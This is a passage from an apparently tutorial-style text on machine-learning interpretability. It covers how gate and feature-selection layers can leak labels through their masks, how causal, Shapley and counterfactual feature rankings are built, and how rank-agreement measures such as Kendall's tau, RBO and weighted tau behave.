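Selections for individual rows are usually averaged to rank features across a dataset. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) does this for 100 genes measured in breast tumours, using each gene's mean mask value for INVASE and the share of tumours in which it was selected for L2X. INVASE ranks CCNB2 and ESR1 at the top, and both have established links to breast cancer. Neither is in L2X's top ten, where the scores all lie between 0.58 and 0.64.

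*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) builds the selection into a single network that works in several steps. At each step the network computes a new mask for the row, multiplies the features by it and processes the result. The mask comes from sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can give low-scoring features a weight of exactly zero, and its entries add up to 1. A penalty on entropy, which is lowest when one feature has all the weight, pushes the masks towards few features. The setting γ controls how much later steps can reuse features. When γ is 1, a feature that received all the weight at one step is unavailable at later steps, and higher values allow more reuse.

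Arık and Pfister combine a row's several masks by weighting each step's mask by the step's contribution, which they define as the sum of the step's positive outputs. They add up the weighted masks and divide by the total, so that the row's scores sum to 1. The table shows this calculation for two days at the kiosk, with two steps and, for simplicity, the same masks on both days. Sunshine has a mask value of zero at both steps.

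| | Price | Hatch thermometer | Wall thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at step 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mask at step 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores on a mild day (contributions 2 and 1) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Scores on a hot day (contributions 0.5 and 2) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two days | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On the mild day, price scores 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 out of a total of 3, or 0.47, and ranks first. On the hot day it ranks last of the three, and in the average it ranks second, behind the hatch thermometer.

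Arık and Pfister justify the scores by noting that a mask value would be the feature's importance if the next step were linear. The steps aren't linear, so this is only an analogy. The contributions are also rough, because they measure the size of a step's outputs before the final layer weights them. A step can therefore count heavily in the ranking even if the final layer gives its outputs almost no weight. A feature with a mask value of zero may still have helped to determine the mask, so Arık and Pfister's statement that such a feature should contribute nothing to the decision is true only of the values that pass through the mask.

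### How a selection can carry the answer

If a selector and a predictor must report the number of heads in two coin tosses, both coins matter equally, and neither determines the answer without the other. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses the numerical form of this example to show how the selector and predictor could be right every time while hiding most of the evidence.

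| First coin | Second coin | What the predictor receives | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | first coin: heads | 2 |
| tails | heads | second coin: heads | 1 |
| heads | tails | second coin: tails | 1 |
| tails | tails | nothing | 0 |

The selector passes the first coin to the predictor only when both coins show heads. The first coin's presence therefore reveals that the hidden coin is also heads, and the predictor can learn to answer 2. Over the four cases, the selector passes on three of the eight values, and every prediction is correct.

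The selector passes the second coin in half of the cases and the first in a quarter, so averaging the masks ranks the second coin higher, although the two are interchangeable. If the selector and predictor had learned the same scheme with the coins swapped, the ranking would be reversed but every prediction would stay the same.

Jethani and colleagues show that training encourages such codes. Suppose the features fully determine the class, and there are at least as many features as classes. If a selector and predictor are trained jointly with a penalty for each selected feature, the best solution passes at most one feature per row. The selector can classify the row itself and assign one feature to each class, so the predictor can read the class from which feature was selected, regardless of its value.

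Jethani and colleagues found this behaviour on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X, limited to one pixel per image, classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, against 97.8% for a network with all the pixels. No single pixel carries that much information about a digit. To measure how informative the selected pixels were, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images from which they had removed each pixel with a probability of one half. EVAL-X could not learn L2X's code, and given L2X's selections it classified only 11.4% of the images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. For INVASE's selections, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% when EVAL-X made the predictions. For L2X's selections on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

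One common test trains a new network on the selected features alone and treats high accuracy as a sign of a good selection. That test would have missed the problem here, because the new network could learn the code as easily as the original predictor did.

The code can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. Suppose kiosk sales depend on price on mild days and on sunshine on hot days. A selector could pass only the price on mild days and only the sunshine on hot ones. The predictor would infer whether the day is mild or hot from which column it receives, so the thermometers would never appear in a mask, even though they matter every day. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example, in which a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts whether a patient will die.

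They tested this on artificial data in which the sign of an eleventh feature determines which of the other ten affect the outcome. The eleventh feature matters in every row, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of rows, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. Ellinson and colleagues explain that a rate near one half is to be expected if the network replaces hidden values with zero, because the selector can hide the feature whenever it is negative and the predictor can take an exact zero to mean a negative value. In their own runs, INVASE selected the feature in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%.

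A mask can carry information about a row when the weights depend on that row's values, as they do in L2X, INVASE and TabNet. Gate layers that apply the same weights to every row avoid this risk because their mask doesn't vary between rows. Gates that open at random without regard to the row, like those of Chang and colleagues, also avoid it.

### Removing the code

Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the predictor on randomly masked rows, as EVAL-X does. The predictor therefore learns nothing from which features are missing, and the selector has to find masks that suit such a predictor. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, and on the artificial data it selected the eleventh feature in every row. The improvement is large, but evaluation with EVAL-X favors REAL-X because EVAL-X is trained the same way as REAL-X's own predictor.

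Oosterhuis and colleagues dispute that this is enough. They built a problem with ten features, each 0 or 1, arranged in five pairs. The outcome is the square of the number of pairs in which both values are 1. Because there are only 1,024 possible rows, they could closely approximate the lowest error achievable with a given average number of features if the choice of features gives no information beyond the selected values. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had lower error than this limit, and TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, which is possible only if the choice of features carries extra information.

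The coin example shows that REAL-X's masks can mislead even when its predictor has learned no code from them. Because the predictor is trained on random masks, it learns to output 1, the average number of heads, when it receives neither coin. The selector, which receives both coins, can therefore pass nothing when they differ, since 1 is then correct, and pass both when they match. Predictions are perfect, with an average of one coin passed per case instead of two. But the empty mask suggests that neither coin mattered, even though the selector needed both to determine that they differed.

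Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues list it among the methods that leak, largely because the two groups define leakage differently. Ellinson and colleagues ask whether the predictor can exploit the pattern of removed features. Oosterhuis and colleagues ask whether the probability of a selection depends on anything outside the selected values. The second definition is stricter, and it is the relevant one for reading the mask as an explanation, because the empty mask fails it but passes the first.

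Oosterhuis and colleagues devised sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) to meet it. The selector begins with no feature values. At each step, it uses only the values it has already uncovered to decide whether to stop or uncover another feature. It can never cover a feature up again, so values that remain hidden cannot affect the selection. In the coin example, it would have to uncover one coin before deciding whether it needed the other, and it would always have to uncover both to be right every time. On images of clothing, SUWR recognized a pair of trousers from two small patches, and the method guarantees that the prediction used nothing else.

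To keep this guarantee, SUWR must choose the first feature before seeing any of the row's values, so the probabilities for that choice are the same for every row. If SUWR may uncover only one feature per row and every combination of values is possible, the choice cannot depend on the row. In a ranking made by averaging the masks, a feature that SUWR always uncovers first would get a perfect score, even if its value made no difference to the prediction for some rows. The masks reliably show which values the predictor used, but not how much each one changed the prediction.

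*Hide&Seek* takes another route, which keeps the joint training. Where older designs replace a hidden value with zero, Ellinson and colleagues blend each value with a random draw from the same column:

new value = m × original value + (1 − m) × random draw

With a mask value m of 0.8, a thermometer reading of 31 and a random draw of 18, the predictor receives 28.4. This could be a real reading, so it gives no sign that anything is missing. A penalty on the average mask value forces the selector to choose among features. The penalty's weight grows with the square of training progress, so it is a quarter of its final strength halfway through. The separate draws can produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as a hot hatch reading beside a cold one from the wall, and a predictor might learn to recognize these. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this in artificial data with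 correlations of up to 0.9, where the selector still picked out the eleventh feature in more than 99.4% of rows. But the selector receives the whole row before it sets the mask, so the design does not meet the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues. Ellinson and colleagues also did not include SUWR among the seven methods they compared with theirs on the original artificial datasets.

Tabular foundation models, which are newer than L2X, INVASE and TabNet, are large networks that predict for a new table from labelled example rows, without being trained on it. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) combines such a model with a separate linear rule for each row. The method first fits one linear rule to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new row, it uses the foundation model's internal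 representation to find similar training rows, then fits a second linear rule to the first rule's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two rules. Each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and the contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the score. Across 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model it uses.

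Even exact contributions can miss the influence of features that act through a choice. Jethani and colleagues had already warned that a network trained to output a linear rule for each row could encode its prediction in the coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues fit their coefficients by regression, which makes such encoding less likely, but they acknowledge that the contributions do not show how features influence the selection of similar rows. At the kiosk, the wall thermometer might help select other hot days but have a coefficient of zero in the rule fitted to them. Typing a different reading into its cell could then select different days and change the forecast, even though its listed contribution was zero.

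## How to make a causal or counterfactual ranking to compare with

To check whether a gate layer's ranking matches causal influence, we need a second ranking, made by changing something and recording what happens. This second ranking depends on what we change and what we record.

Suppose the kiosk's till breaks, and the owner estimates each day's sales from two columns: the warmth of the day and the number of empty tubs at closing time. Call warmth X1, sales Y and the tub count X3, each as a difference from its average. Warmth follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and

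Y = X1 + noise

X3 = Y + noise

The two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Warm weather sells cones, and selling cones empties tubs.

The best estimate of sales from these two columns is (X1 + X3)/2. Warmth alone gives an estimate of X1, which misses the noise in sales. The difference X3 − X1 is the sum of the two noise terms, which are equally large on average, so the best guess at the noise in sales is half the difference. Adding this to X1 gives X1 + (X3 − X1)/2 = (X1 + X3)/2. Suppose a network has learned exactly this rule.

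### Three effects of the same change

Let f be the network's output, and suppose feature i changes from a to b. The three causal effects are:

input effect = E[f(b, other inputs)] − E[f(a, other inputs)]

total effect on the prediction = E[f | do(Xᵢ = b)] − E[f | do(Xᵢ = a)]

effect on the outcome = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = b)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = a)]

E is an average over many days. In the first formula, the other inputs keep their values from the data. The notation do(Xᵢ = b), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the variable Xᵢ to b in the world, regardless of what usually determines it. Other variables can then change as a result.

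The table gives each effect for an increase of one standard deviation, which is 1 for warmth and √3 (about 1.73) for the tub count.

| | Warmth (X1) | Tub count (X3) |
|---|---|---|
| Input effect | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Total effect on the prediction | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Effect on the outcome | 1.00 | 0 |

Raising only the warmth figure in the table by one unit raises the estimate by half a unit. When a day really is one unit warmer, people buy one more unit of ice cream and empty one more unit of tubs, so both inputs rise and the estimate goes up by a full unit. If someone adds empty tubs to the pile, the estimate rises by 0.87 for every 1.73 extra, but neither the weather nor the sales change.

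The tub count therefore ranks first by input effect and last by the other two measures. The input-effect ranking also depends on the unit of change, because the two effects are equal when measured per unit instead of per standard deviation.

### Average causal effect

An input effect requires no knowledge of the world. We type the same value into one column of every row, run the network, average the outputs, and repeat with other values. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, build their average causal effect on this procedure:

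ACE(α) = E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the first term averaged uniformly over the feature's range of α values. For the network above, a range centred on zero gives a baseline of zero, and the average causal effect of either feature at value α is α/2. Each feature gets a curve, so ranking the features requires choosing how to reduce each curve to a single number, such as by averaging its absolute height over the values in the data.

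Running every row for every value is slow, and with many inputs the averages are noisy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore approximate the average from a single row:

E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ × Σⱼₖ (curvature of f at μ in xⱼ and xₖ) × covariance(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here μ is the row of column averages with feature i set to α, and the curvatures are second derivatives. The approximation assumes a smooth network. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero, and the output is a weighted sum of them, the curvature is zero almost everywhere and the formula reduces to the network's output at μ. For a single unit that outputs max(0, x), where x follows a standard normal distribution, the formula gives 0 instead of the true average of 0.40. With a few dozen columns, the slow procedure is usually practical and avoids this problem.

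One of their experiments shows why we should compare a ranking with the trained network as well as with how the data were generated. They generated sequences in which the first three values all indicated the class, and trained a network that classified 98.94% of them correctly. The network had not used the third value, so that value's average causal effect of zero was correct, though it looked like a mistake. When they replaced the third value with noise in a million test sequences, no prediction changed. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, and replacing the second changed nine.

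Integrated gradients, a rival method, did give the third value some importance. It adds up the network's slope in each input along a straight line from a reference row to the actual row. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) also interprets these scores causally, as an average of the effects of many tiny changes, but warns that they don't reveal everything about a network's causal structure. The score for one input also depends on the values of the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with the product a × b, using 2 as the reference value for both inputs. When a is 3, its score is about 3.5 if b is 5 and about 51 if b is 100. Averaging over the other inputs removes this dependence.

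Their method assumes that inputs don't cause one another, although a hidden common cause may link them. Warmth and the tub count violate this assumption. The values 0.50 and 0.87 are still correct as input effects, because nothing inside the network connects one input to another, but 0.50 is not the total effect of warmth.

Papers use the term "average causal effect" for different quantities, so the term alone doesn't show which effect a paper measured. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the total effect on the prediction. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) uses it for a signed measure of how far an intervention shifts a probability distribution.

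### Shapley values with interventions

Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, have an exact formula. If v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in the set S, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. Computing this sum is the same as revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what feature i adds. The formula doesn't specify how to treat the unknown features when we fix the known ones, and researchers disagree about this.

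Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's real features from the numbers given to the algorithm as inputs. Changing those numbers doesn't change the object, so they argue that the unknown inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. The only causal knowledge this requires is that inputs cause outputs. They object to adjusting the unknown inputs to whatever values normally accompany the known ones. In their example, the model returns its first input and ignores the second, which is always an identical copy. If both are equally often 0 and 1, adjusting the unknown inputs gives the ignored input a score of plus or minus 1/4, while their method gives it zero.

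In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) let the unknown features respond to the known ones as they would in the world. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, applied to two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. Janzing and colleagues' version gives both predictions the same explanation, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter. That version also gives no credit to a root cause, such as the season, that acts only through other features.

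Each side is right about a different effect. Janzing and colleagues' values describe input effects, so they are the natural comparison for a gate layer when the user wants to know how the network responds. Heskes and colleagues' values describe total effects on the prediction but do not always rank features by the size of those effects, as the kiosk example shows.

If we set warmth to x₁ before knowing the tub count, the expected tub count also becomes x₁, and the estimate moves from 0 to x₁. If we set warmth after the tub count, the estimate moves by x₁/2. Warmth's score is the average of these two changes, ¾x₁, and the tub count's score is the rest of the estimate, ½x₃ − ¼x₁. The table gives the standard deviation of each score over many days.

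| Version of the Shapley value | Warmth | Tub count |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs unaffected | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Unknown features respond, all orders | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unknown features respond, causes always first | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The middle version gives an exact tie, although the total effects are 1.00 and 0.87. This happens because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, a Shapley value averages over interventions on many sets of features, while a causal effect comes from an intervention on one set. In their artificial data, the causal Shapley values differed from the reference effects by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.08 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. On a dataset of protein signals, the causal Shapley values were closer, with a difference of 0.32 compared with 0.71. These gaps reflect both estimation error and the difference in definition, so they are weak evidence of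 how well either method achieves its own aim.

### What a causal graph adds

Calculating total effects requires a description of how features influence each other. This is usually a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. To calculate the total effect of warmth, we fit a rule that predicts the tub count from warmth, set warmth to a new value, recalculate the tub count with the rule, and pass both numbers to the network. With more features, we recalculate each affected feature after its causes.

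The direction of the arrows in a causal graph can rarely be determined from the data. The same kiosk data would fit a graph in which the tub count caused warmth, though that is implausible. The fitted rule would then raise warmth by a third of a unit for each extra unit of tubs, and the total effects would be 0.50 for warmth and 1.15 for the tub count. If a hidden cause affected both warmth and the tub count, and neither affected the other, the total effects would equal the input effects. Heskes and colleagues make the same point with four causal models that produce identical data but require different explanations.

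A graph also lets us split a total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. In a fair model, status might be allowed to affect the prediction through education but not directly. They build these indirect paths into the network by connecting its inputs according to a graph the user supplies.

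They describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect parts, but under their formulas this holds for linear models and not in general. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs and the second always copies the first, raising the first from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 1. But raising either input while the other stays at 0 has no effect, so the two parts sum to 0. Heskes and colleagues make the parts add up to the total by measuring the indirect part after the first input has taken its new value.

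Reddy and colleagues also assume that no hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded variables. For a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, they drew the graph from domain knowledge and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. They calculated the "true" effects from that graph, so an error in the graph would also make the ranking used for comparison less reliable.

The effect on the outcome is the hardest to obtain, because the network contains no reliable record of it. A randomized experiment is best, such as the owner's coin toss over prices. Without one, the standard method is adjustment:

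E[Y | do(X = a)] = average over S of E[Y | X = a, S]

The set S must account for the common causes of X and Y, and it must not contain any effect of X. Warmth has no causes in the kiosk example, so S can be empty, and a regression of sales on warmth alone gives the right answer, 1. Adding the tub count to the regression improves the prediction but gives both features a coefficient of ½, the same wrong values the network learned.

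### Rankings from changes that flip a decision

A counterfactual ranking starts from a decision. Suppose the owner orders a second delivery for the next day whenever the estimate exceeds 1. On one day warmth was 1 and the tub count was 3, so the estimate was 2 and the owner ordered. To build the ranking, we work out what would have had to differ for the owner not to order.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, give the standard formula for finding such a case:

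counterfactual = the x′ that minimizes loss(M(x′), target) + λ × distance(x, x′)

M is the model, x is the actual case, and λ sets the weight given to staying close to x. DiCE, a widely used software library, searches for several counterfactuals at once. It favours ones that stay close to x, change few features and differ from one another. Depending on its settings, it finds them by random trial and error or by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates.

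The simplest ranking counts how often each feature changes. If the tub count differs from its original value in 40 of 50 counterfactuals, it scores 0.8. The count ignores the size of each change, and it depends on how the search measures distance. On the day in question, warmth and the tub count must fall by 2 units between them. The closest case depends on what "close" means:

| Distance to minimize | Change in warmth | Change in tub count |
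|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes, in standard deviations | 0 | −2 |
| Straight-line distance, in standard deviations | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Straight-line distance, in original units | −1 | −1 |

Under the first distance, only the tub count changes, so it ranks first. Under the other two, both features change, so they tie. The ranking differs even though the network and the day are the same for all three distances.

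Counterfactuals can also describe cases that hardly ever occur. Lowering warmth alone to −1 would cancel the delivery, but the result would be a cold day with a tub count of 3, which happens on about one in 430 days that cold. A real network's training data would include few such days, so its output for them might be very unreliable, and the ranking would be partly based on that output.

Moraffah and colleagues describe a proposal by Karimi and others to search for the smallest feasible action while letting the other features respond according to a causal graph. If the owner could shade the square and cool the day by one unit, the tub count would also fall by one, and the estimate would drop to 1. This requires changing warmth by 1.00 standard deviations, whereas removing enough tubs requires a change of 1.15. Warmth now ranks first, as it did for the total effect on the prediction.

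### Necessity and sufficiency

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues proposed two scores in 2021 that separate different ways of mattering to a decision. Moraffah and colleagues give the formulas, which amount to:

necessity = probability that the decision flips when we change feature i and keep the rest

sufficiency = probability that the decision stays the same when we keep feature i and let the rest vary

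For the kiosk's day, we can draw the new values at random from each column. Changing only the warmth cancels the delivery 16% of the time, compared with 72% for changing only the tub count. Keeping only the warmth preserves the delivery 28% of the time, compared with 84% for keeping only the tub count. The tub count scores higher on both measures, which is consistent with its larger input effect.

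The necessity and sufficiency scores differ under other ordering rules. If the owner ordered only when both columns were high, each feature would be necessary but not sufficient. If one high column were enough and both were high, each would be sufficient but not necessary. Anyone comparing a gate layer with a counterfactual ranking therefore has to say which score produced the ranking.

### Comparing the changes that work with those that fail

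CID, short for Counterfactual Importance Distribution, also uses the attempts that fail. For one case, Conti and colleagues generate 50 altered versions that flip the decision and 50 that don't. They draw a smooth curve of each feature's values in either group, and score the feature by how little the two curves overlap:

score = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The curves p and q each enclose an area of 1. The score is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the versions that flip the decision have temperatures spread evenly from 10 to 20 degrees, and the others from 15 to 25. The curves share an area of 0.5 and together cover 1.5, so the score for temperature is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67.

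Conti and colleagues tested CID on numerical features in diabetes and heart-disease data. They compared it with DiCE's own importance scores, SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. On the diabetes data, CID shared 46% to 57% of its top four features with each of the other methods, which shared 67% to 84% with one another. They interpret the lower overlap as a sign that CID gives a complementary view of the model. But the diabetes data have only eight features, so two random sets of four would share half their features on average.

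They also replaced each method's top features with average values, one after another, and measured the mean drop in the predicted probability. On the diabetes data, the drop was 0.54 for CID, compared with 0.13 for SHAP and LIME and 0.05 for DiCE. When they switched DiCE from random search to the genetic algorithm, CID's drop fell to 0.12 and its advantage disappeared. Agreement between the old and new top four features was only 16%, far below chance, so the two searches favoured systematically different features. Other ways of smoothing the curves gave a drop of about 0.16. The heart-disease results are hard to use because several scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average difference between two probabilities.

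The published version of CID is therefore a weak benchmark for a gate layer, because a mismatch could come from the layer, the search for counterfactuals or the smoothing.

### When the average effect is zero

Average causal effects can fail even when we calculate them exactly. The staircase lamp is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up, a rule called exclusive-or. Suppose a model has learned this rule, and each switch is up half the time.

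If we set the first switch to up, the lamp is lit whenever the second is down, which is half the time. If we set it to down, the lamp is lit whenever the second is up, also half the time. The first switch's average causal effect is therefore ½ − ½ = 0, and so is the second's. Yet flipping either switch changes the prediction in every case. A ranking by average causal effect would rank both switches equal to a column the model ignores, and a gate layer that correctly gave them high weights would appear to be wrong.

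Each switch's average effect is zero only because the other switch is up half the time. If people leave the second switch up 90% of the time, the lamp lights 10% of the time when the first is set to up and 90% of the time when it is set to down. The first switch then has an average effect of −0.8, while the second's is still zero because the first is still up half the time. A ranking by the size of these effects would put the first switch far above the second, even though they play the same part in the rule.

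Shapley values for individual cases do give the fair switches nonzero scores. Heskes and colleagues calculate that each switch receives +1/4 when the lamp is lit and −1/4 when it is not, so the average absolute score is 1/4 for both. Their figures also show a weakness in the version that always reveals causes first. If we declare that the first switch comes before the second, even though neither influences the other, the scores for a lit lamp become 0 and 1/2.

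A simpler fix is to take the absolute value of the change in each row before averaging. Each fair switch then scores 1, and a column the model ignores scores 0. But small changes in opposite directions no longer cancel, so a column that slightly changes the output of an imperfectly trained network also gets a positive score.

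## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Once we have a gate ranking and a causal ranking of the same features, we can express their agreement as a single number. The usual choice is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The two standard versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau:

rho = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / [n(n² − 1)]

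tau = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of features, and each d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings. C is the number of pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and n(n − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs.

Suppose the causal ranking of six features is A, B, C, D, E, F. If the gate layer swaps A and B, each is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. One of the 15 pairs is in the wrong order, so tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Swapping E and F instead gives the same rho and tau.

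If the gate layer ranks A last, A is five places off and the others are each one off. The squared differences add up to 30, so rho falls to 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. Five pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Rho falls further because it squares the distances. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly uses tau where individual swaps matter and rho for overall trends. Tau is also easier to interpret, since (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order.

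In a longer list, the same mistake barely lowers either score. With 100 features, if the most influential one comes last and the rest are in order, the squared differences add up to 9,900. Rho is then 0.94, the same as for one swap of neighbours among six features. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.96. A high rho or tau therefore doesn't show that a ranking has correctly identified the most influential feature.

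### Measures that favour the top of the list

In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) found the problem when he ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of how central they are. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important pages, share 18 of their top 20 pages, yet their tau is only 0.75. Harmonic centrality and closeness have a tau of 0.92 but share none of their top 20 pages. Most pairs in such a list involve obscure pages, so those pairs largely determine tau.

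The simplest remedy is top-k overlap, the share of the top k features that the two rankings have in common. It ignores order within the top k, and the result depends on the choice of k. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also proposes a stricter version, rank agreement, which counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. This can be too strict. In the 100-feature example, every feature is at least one place off, so rank agreement is zero even though 99 features are in the same order in both lists. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) also uses average overlap, which is the mean of the overlaps for the top one, the top two and so on up to k.

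Rank-biased overlap (RBO) extends this to the whole list, with weights that shrink at each step:

RBO = (1 − p) × [A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …]

A₁ is the overlap of the top one item, A₂ of the top two, and so on. The setting p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes p as the persistence of a reader moving down the list, who reads 5 items on average if p is 0.8 and 10 if p is 0.9.

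The sum has infinitely many terms, which inflates the scores of short lists. After the last feature, the overlap is 1 at every further step, and the standard calculation includes those steps. With six features and p at 0.9, two opposite rankings therefore have an RBO of 0.68, and unrelated rankings average 0.78. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) stops the sum at the last rank instead. Without rescaling, two identical rankings of six features would then score only 0.47.

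Vigna's remedy is a weighted tau. Each feature's weight is 1 divided by its position, and each pair counts by the sum of its two weights. Among six features, the top pair counts 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, while the bottom pair counts 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.37. Swapping the top two now gives a weighted tau of 0.76, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.94. On Wikipedia, the weighted tau was 0.95 between incoming links and PageRank, and 0.28 between harmonic centrality and closeness. The result depends on how fast the weights fall. When Vigna used a slower, logarithmic decline, the values were almost the same as for plain tau. With a faster, quadratic decline, all the measures except closeness were nearly indistinguishable from one another.

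A feature has a position in each ranking, so the user also has to choose which ranking supplies the weights. The table shows the effect of this choice for two mistakes, each of which misplaces one feature in a list of 100 and leaves the other 99 in the right order.

| Measure | Most influential feature ranked last | Least influential feature ranked first | Average for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
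| Spearman's rho | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Top-10 overlap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average overlap, top 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Weighted tau, causal positions | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Weighted tau, gate positions | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weighted tau, mean of the two | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |

Only the two one-sided versions of weighted tau distinguish overlooking the main cause from promoting a useless feature. Vigna recommends averaging them when neither ranking is a reference. When we test a gate layer, the causal ranking is the reference, so reporting both values is more informative than reporting their mean.

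Weighted tau can also emphasize the wrong end of a ranking if the scores run in the wrong direction. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the sign of its scores before computing weighted tau, on the assumption that the calculation puts the lowest score first. Vigna's definition puts the highest score first, so reversing the sign in software that follows it would emphasize the bottom of the list.

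### Ties and missing signs

Some gate layers set many weights to exactly zero, which leaves those features tied. Sorting software still lists them in some order, often the order of the table's columns. If it does this in both rankings, the rankings appear to agree perfectly on the tied features. Corsi and Urbano found similarly inflated agreement in search results when they broke ties by document number.

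Suppose 15 of 20 features have a gate weight of zero and no causal effect, and the gate layer puts the other five in exactly the wrong order. The same pair of rankings can then yield very different scores:

| Treatment of ties | Score |
|---|---|
| Tau, ties broken by column order | 0.89 |
| Tau-b, which leaves out pairs tied in both rankings | 0.76 |
| Tau-a, the average over all ways of breaking the ties | 0.34 |
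| Tau on the five features with an effect | −1.00 |
| Rho, with tied features sharing their average position | 0.95 |

The high scores come from correctly separating the five features that matter from the 15 that don't. Ranking those five in the right order is a different task, so the two tasks need separate scores.

Corsi and Urbano advise choosing a method based on what a tie means. Two features with gate weights of exactly zero really are equal, so tau-b suits them. Ties at a stochastic gate's upper limit of 1 may hide a real order. If the other ranking is a reference, tau-a suits these ties better because it treats them as lost information.

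Tau-b can score a correct gate layer too low if the causal ranking has no ties. Estimated effects are rarely exactly zero, so 15 features without any effect would end up in a random order. Even if the gate layer gave all 15 a weight of zero and ordered the other five perfectly, tau-b could average no more than √(85/190) = 0.67. Treating effects as tied when their margins of error include zero avoids this penalty.

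Another option is to leave out the zeros. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) does this with one set of scores to keep zeros from inflating rho. For a gate layer, we should leave out only features that are zero in both rankings, because excluding every feature with a gate weight of zero would also remove any influential feature that the layer had wrongly discarded.

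The comparison needs to use the absolute sizes of the causal effects, because causal effects have a sign and most gate weights do not. For example, a higher price lowers the sales forecast. If price has the largest effect of six features and the only negative one, sorting the signed effects from highest to lowest puts price last. A gate layer that ranked all six features correctly by effect size would then have a rho of only 0.14.

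That leaves the direction of each effect untested. The practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* said they consider two explanations to disagree if a top feature raises the prediction in one and lowers it in the other. This test can't be applied to a gate layer. Even in designs that allow negative gate weights, the sign doesn't show the direction of the effect, because reversing the signs of a gate weight and of the weights after it leaves the network's output unchanged.

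### Chance and sampling error

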